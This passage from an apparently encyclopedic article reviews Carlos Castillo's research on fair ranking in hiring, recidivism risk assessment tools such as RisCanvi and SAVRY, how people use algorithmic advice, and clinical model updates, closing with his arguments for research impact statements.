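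Fabris and colleagues explain this by suggesting that people with limited time look closely only at candidates who seem promising. A low place and signs of foreignness both make a candidate seem less promising, so a high place can only make up for the foreignness. Where position bias was weak, the order of candidates made almost no difference to the balance (an RDD of 0.04 for the discriminatory order and 0.00 for positive action). This comparison is less secure than the main one, because the team sorted tasks into strong and weak position bias by participants' behaviour, not at random. The article also swaps the descriptions of the two categories, probably by mistake.

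Names alone didn't seem to hurt candidates' chances. Long-term residents made the shortlist 18% of the time and Europeans 17%, but recent migrants only 12%, so recent migrants account for nearly all of the gap. Their wording may be part of the cause, since raters who saw no names or organisations also scored them 7% lower than long-term residents. But they were 29% less likely to make the shortlist, and the wording is unlikely to explain all of that difference.

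Under some conditions, people chose more candidates from further down the list. If position didn't matter, half of the choices would come from the bottom half. The actual share was 31% for jobs with similar candidates, such as driver, and 18% for jobs where candidates differed more, such as frontend developer. Showing full profiles raised the share from 22% to 27%, which surprised the team, who had expected the extra scrolling to put people off. Telling people about an AI made no significant difference.

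Interviews with 12 recruiters, who thought aloud as they chose candidates, suggest a reason for the preference for locals. Four looked for candidates already based near the job, and one called relocation "risky and costly". Most read the list from the top down, and most guessed wrongly how the system had sorted it, for instance assuming that it used years of experience. A recruiter who thinks the most experienced people come first has a reason to stop early. Fabris and colleagues recommend showing full profiles by default, delaying the display of names and schools, and monitoring who is shortlisted as well as who ranks where.

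### An earlier study that found fair ranking can help

Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju had run a larger experiment without Castillo, reported in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?* (2020). They asked 1,079 crowd workers to choose four of ten candidates for each of three jobs. The data came from TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs. Three of the ten candidates were women, mostly ranked near the bottom. Det-Greedy, a generalisation of FA\*IR, produced the fair order. The table shows how often participants' first choice was a woman.

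| Job | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

Fair ranking brought women's share of first choices close to their 30% share of the candidates. A random order achieved more than half of this gain, so that part came from dropping TaskRabbit's order. Across all four choices, the gain was smaller, at most about five percentage points. Fair ranking also helped less in the set of candidates where the women had completed far fewer jobs than the men. In that set, women received only 12.3% of first choices for moving assistance, even with fair ranking.

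The two studies agree more than their framing suggests. In both, moving disadvantaged candidates up the list got more of them chosen, and in the Fabris study it removed nearly the whole gap. But Fabris and colleagues do undermine the use of exposure as a measure of success. An employer who only equalises exposure could still shortlist unequally without knowing it.

Neither experiment tested FA\*IR, and the orderings in the Fabris study were more extreme than a real employer would probably use. Crowd workers may know little about the job and have no colleague or client to satisfy, so their choices can't show how large the effect would be in a real company. The 12 recruiters have experience, but they came through the researchers' professional networks and are too few to give reliable rates.

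Synthetic profiles let researchers give two groups equal qualifications, which real CVs never quite allow, and so separate the effect of being foreign from that of ability. But these profiles had no career gaps or personal motivation, and the job descriptions gave no salary. The experiments also ended at the shortlist, so they can't show who would have got the job or done it well.

Other researchers can check some of this with *Shortlisted CVs* (2025), the study's public dataset, which contains the job descriptions, synthetic profiles, rankings and participants' decisions. FINDHR has also published code that generates synthetic CVs for tourism, education and the arts, so a team could repeat the experiment in fields that the ten jobs didn't cover, preferably with working recruiters.

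## Studies of decision tools in justice and medicine

Since about 2019, Castillo has also studied tools that advise people on decisions about prisoners and patients. As with the recruiters, a person makes the final choice, so the research covers both the quality of the advice and how people use it.

### What a risk assessment tool asks and produces

A risk assessment tool is a structured questionnaire or model that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend. Prisons in Catalonia have used one called RisCanvi since 2009. Portela, Castillo and colleagues describe how it works in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (2024). Staff answer 43 items from the prisoner's file and from interviews, usually every six months. The items cover topics such as criminal record, family, money, drug use and response to treatment, and the usual answers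 are yes, maybe or no. An algorithm turns the answers into risk levels for several outcomes, such as violent reoffending and self-injury. A team of professionals then reaches its own decision, and judges take the assessment into account when they rule on parole.

The juvenile system uses a different tool, SAVRY (Structured Assessment of Violence Risk in Youth). A professional rates a young person on a fixed list of factors and then judges the overall risk without using a formula to add up the ratings.

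### SAVRY against machine learning

*Why Machine Learning May Lead to Unfairness* (2019), by Marius Miron, Songül Tolan, Emilia Gómez and Castillo, compared SAVRY with machine learning on Catalan juvenile records and won a best paper award. The machine learning models predicted reoffending slightly better, with an AUC (the measure used to test AIDR) of 0.71 against 0.64 for SAVRY. Guessing would score 0.5. Castillo's site, chato.cl, lists Miron as first author, but other researchers cite work on these records under Tolan's name.

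The models were less fair than SAVRY, which did reasonably well on three common fairness measures. The models tended to overrate the risk of males and foreigners. Foreigners who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as Spanish nationals to be wrongly labeled high-risk. This happened even when the models were not given sex or nationality.

In a follow-up, the same four researchers examined two causes. One was correlated items, the problem Castillo's 2016 tutorial had described. The other was that the groups reoffended at different rates, which can produce unequal false alarm rates even when a tool works equally well for everyone.

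In a hypothetical example, the tool assesses two groups of 100 people. It flags 80% of the reoffenders in each, and two thirds of the people it flags in each group go on to reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 25 |
| Reoffenders the tool flags | 40 | 20 |
| Non-reoffenders the tool flags | 20 | 10 |
| All non-reoffenders | 50 | 75 |
| False alarm rate | 40% | 13% |

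A person in group A who was never going to reoffend is three times as likely to get a false alarm. In general:

$$\text{false alarm rate} = s \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot \frac{r}{1-r}$$

Here s is the share of reoffenders the tool flags, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and r is the group's reoffending rate. If r differs between the two groups, then s, v and the false alarm rate can't all be equal unless the tool never flags a non-reoffender, so someone has to choose which of them to let differ.

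Reoffending rates probably explain only part of the gap for foreigners. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) reports reoffending rates of 42% for foreigners and 37% for nationals across 17,542 releases from Catalan prisons. By the formula above, that difference would produce about 23% more false alarms for foreigners, far from double. It would be 78% more for people under 30, half of whom reoffended, compared with 36% of older people. The juvenile rates may have been further apart, but correlated items seem to be a large part of the problem.

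The findings are also less reliable for smaller groups, such as people of one particular nationality. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) includes a test on 4,652 Catalan juvenile cases, 34% of which ended in reoffending. In small groups, the fairness measures were so uncertain that it was almost impossible to tell whether the model was fair.

### Rebuilding RisCanvi

For adults, the original RisCanvi gave each item a whole-number weight chosen by a group of experts. Castillo and his doctoral student Marzieh Karimi-Haghighi kept the items but used machine learning to set the weights from data on people who left prison between 2010 and 2013. According to Portela and colleagues, this raised the AUC for violent reoffending from 0.72 to 0.76. The new model was a logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted items, and it had a higher AUC than a neural network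 (0.69) and a random forest (0.73).

That gain is small and comes from only 597 cases. Some of the learned weights are also hard to defend. Alcohol abuse lowered the predicted risk, whereas the experts had added three points for it. Weight can shift between correlated items, so this is weak evidence about how alcohol abuse relates to risk, but it would be hard to explain to a prisoner who had stopped drinking.

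Singh and Castillo addressed both problems in their 2026 study. Data had been scarce because reoffending is hard to establish. Courts are slow, so a person may finish a sentence and then return to prison for a crime committed before that sentence. Singh and Castillo worked with researchers from the Catalan Department of Justice to turn the legal rules into a program that labels each release, and corrected it until its labels matched the experts'. Their dataset is about 17 times as large as the one behind the current RisCanvi. They also barred negative weights, so that progress in rehabilitation cannot raise a person's score.

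Singh and Castillo tested several models on the 1,881 people who left prison in 2019. CatBoost is a more complex method that an outside audit had recommended to replace RisCanvi. The last column shows Singh and Castillo's own proposal.

| | RisCanvi | CatBoost | Lowest-risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.5% | 63.6% | 71.2% |
| Reoffenders missed | 84.3% | 12.1% | 31.1% |
| False alarms among non-reoffenders | 5.2% | 46.6% | 27.8% |
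| Largest false alarm gap between groups, in points | 7.5 | 11.4 | 0.5 |

Because 71% of these people did not reoffend, a tool that called everyone low risk would have been about as accurate as RisCanvi.

The lowest-risk policy is based on the fact that many different formulas are about equally accurate. Singh and Castillo collected 78 of them, with clearly different weights. Two picked at random agreed 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of the people. For the rest, the result depends on which formula the prison service adopts. Singh and Castillo would give each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas produces, following the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Prisoners usually can't see the formula, so they can't show that an equally accurate one would have given them a lower score.

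This model is more lenient than the other new models but stricter than RisCanvi. On the 2019 releases, it would have caught about 290 more reoffenders than RisCanvi and wrongly flagged about 300 more people who did not reoffend. Whether that is an improvement depends on what a flag leads to. It probably is if flagged people get extra support, but if they are refused parole, wrongly flagging 300 more people is a serious harm. The tiny gap between groups also needs confirming, since it was 14.2 points on the training data.

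### What people do with the advice

An accurate score helps only if the people who see it use it well. Manuel Portela led an experiment with 609 participants on how people use scores. Of these participants, 541 were crowd workers living in Catalonia, and 68 were students and professionals from data science, criminology and the prison system.

All participants judged the same eleven cases, which the team had made by mixing the features of similar real prisoners. For each case, they read 23 RisCanvi answers and estimated the risk that the person would be back in prison within two years. Most then saw a prediction from the machine learning version of RisCanvi, shown as a category, a percentage or a score out of ten depending on their group, and could revise their estimate. The table gives the average AUC for people who saw percentages.

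| Participants | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, second round | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Crowd workers, third round | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Data science students | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Data science professionals | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Justice professionals, first group | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Justice professionals, second group | 0.55 | 0.70 |

Nearly every group improved, but the advice helped crowd workers less than their gain implies. Crowd workers who saw no advice scored 0.65, almost as high as those who did. Portela and colleagues suggest that people who expected advice put less effort into their first guess, in which case part of the gain only made up for that lower effort.

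Experts in criminology and prisons revised 37% of their predictions, compared with 26% for crowd workers and 13% for data scientists. Some of the experts thought they were looking at the real RisCanvi, despite being told otherwise, so they may have revised more because they trusted a familiar tool. In the focus groups, data scientists described settling midway between their own estimate and the algorithm's, while experts kept their own estimate when they felt sure of it.

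Portela and colleagues conclude that professionals and data scientists outperform crowd workers, which matters because most such experiments rely on crowd workers. The evidence is mixed. The second group of justice professionals initially performed worse than the crowd workers, and only six of them saw percentages. Three of the eleven cases involved reoffenders, so one unusual case can shift the results a lot. *Man and machine* (2026) raises a broader problem with such laboratory studies, in which participants see only consistent, relevant facts, whereas real evaluators also meet the prisoner.

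In the focus groups, some professionals said that they "compensate" when filling in RisCanvi, lowering one answer to offset another until the total matches their own view of the person. The score then partly reflects the judgement they already held, and any new model trained on those answers will be trained on the adjustments too. Psychologists worried that judges might set aside a written report in favour of the score. The experts considered a risk above 30% high, while some data scientists didn't consider 50% high.

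Few participants wanted the computer to decide alone. Most preferred a system that makes suggestions and leaves the expert free to choose something else.

Marina Estévez-Almenzar, Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Castillo studied the same problem in face matching, where a person decides whether two photographs show the same individual. In *Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (2025), they varied the difficulty of the comparison and the accuracy of the machine's advice. When the pairs were difficult, people were less accurate and worse at telling whether the advice was right. Human oversight is therefore a weaker safeguard in difficult cases, which are also where people most need the machine's help.

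### Updating a clinical model

Hospitals also have to update their models as patients and treatments change. *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates* (Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues, 2026), with Castillo as last author, examines how updates affect individual patients. The researchers used glucose readings from 496 people under 20 with type 1 diabetes to predict which weeks would bring more than three episodes of severely high blood sugar. They split the data into six periods and compared four policies: never update, retrain on the latest period only, retrain on a random sample of all past data, or retrain on all of it. Retraining on all past data gave the most stable predictions and an average AUC of about 0.65, compared with about 0.61 without updates.

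Even so, up to 7% of predictions flipped from one version to the next, with no new information about the patient. Flips were more common for girls, older children and children from poorer or less educated households. Predictions were unstable for 5.4% of patients from lower-income households, compared with 3.6% of those from higher-income ones. Letting the model abstain on unfamiliar cases didn't solve this, because it abstained more often on poorer children, whose doctors then got no advice.

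Bilionis and colleagues also report that retraining on only the latest data consistently widened the gaps between groups. Their averages don't quite support "consistently", since the gaps in how often boys and girls got a high-risk prediction were smallest under that policy. The case is stronger for checking each update than for any one way of updating.

### Castillo's public positions

Castillo has brought these questions to wider audiences in a 2024 keynote, "Human factors and algorithmic fairness", at the European Conference on Information Retrieval, and by taking part in "Algorithmic Societies", a programme at the Barcelona cultural centre CCCB. Castillo's most explicit positions are in co-authored papers.

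In the 2026 paper, Singh and Castillo say that prisons should use risk tools only to support trained professionals, who must be free to overrule them. They also write that "rehabilitation programs should not be driven by RisCanvi", because a model that predicts reoffending doesn't show which programme would prevent it. They take no position on whether prisons should exist. They warn that the EU AI Act's requirement to evaluate high-risk systems periodically may lead to retraining, and that a new model could give less weight to the things a prisoner has worked to improve.

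Olteanu, Ekstrand, Castillo and colleagues (2023) argue in *Responsible AI Research Needs Impact Statements Too* that researchers who study the harms of AI should have to write about the harms their own work might cause. Major machine learning conferences such as NeurIPS already asked for similar statements, partly because people in responsible AI had called for them. The responsible AI conferences, including FAccT, which Castillo had helped to run, had no such rule.

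Good intentions are not enough, in their view. A team that makes a system fairer may help to legitimise a system that nobody should have built, or may take for granted that it works at all. They ask for four separate statements:

- how the authors' background and goals shaped the work;
- which ethical problems came up during the research, and what the authors did about them;
- the limits of the methods;
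- what harm might follow once other people use the results.

The last two are easy to confuse with the second. If a team pays crowd workers to label hateful posts, any distress this causes the workers is an ethical problem during the study. If other teams then do the same because of the paper, that is an adverse impact. Olteanu and colleagues consider the statements most urgent for research on people with little power to object, such as prisoners and asylum seekers. Castillo's own background statement is short: they are "influenced by a perspective centered on computing research, computing applications, and computing education".

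The strongest objection is that the statements could become a ritual. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) calls this an "ethics stamp" on poorly conceived research, and recommends that researchers think about impacts before a project starts. A related weakness is that authors write the statements alone. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) notes that NeurIPS did not explicitly require authors to involve the communities that might be harmed. People who missed a danger while designing a study may well miss it again when writing the statement. Olteanu and colleagues accept much of this. They call the statements "not a panacea" and add that too many requirements could put researchers off.

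Singh and Castillo's paper includes both a background statement and an adverse impact statement. According to press reports mentioned in the adverse impact statement, prosecutors have opposed parole by citing high RisCanvi scores that the evaluation team had already lowered. This is useful to anyone thinking of adopting a new model, and a reader couldn't learn it from the error rates. But Singh and Castillo also say that their lives are "far removed" from those of prisoners, and the experts they worked with came from the department that runs RisCanvi. A statement can acknowledge this gap, but filling it would require involving prisoners in the research.
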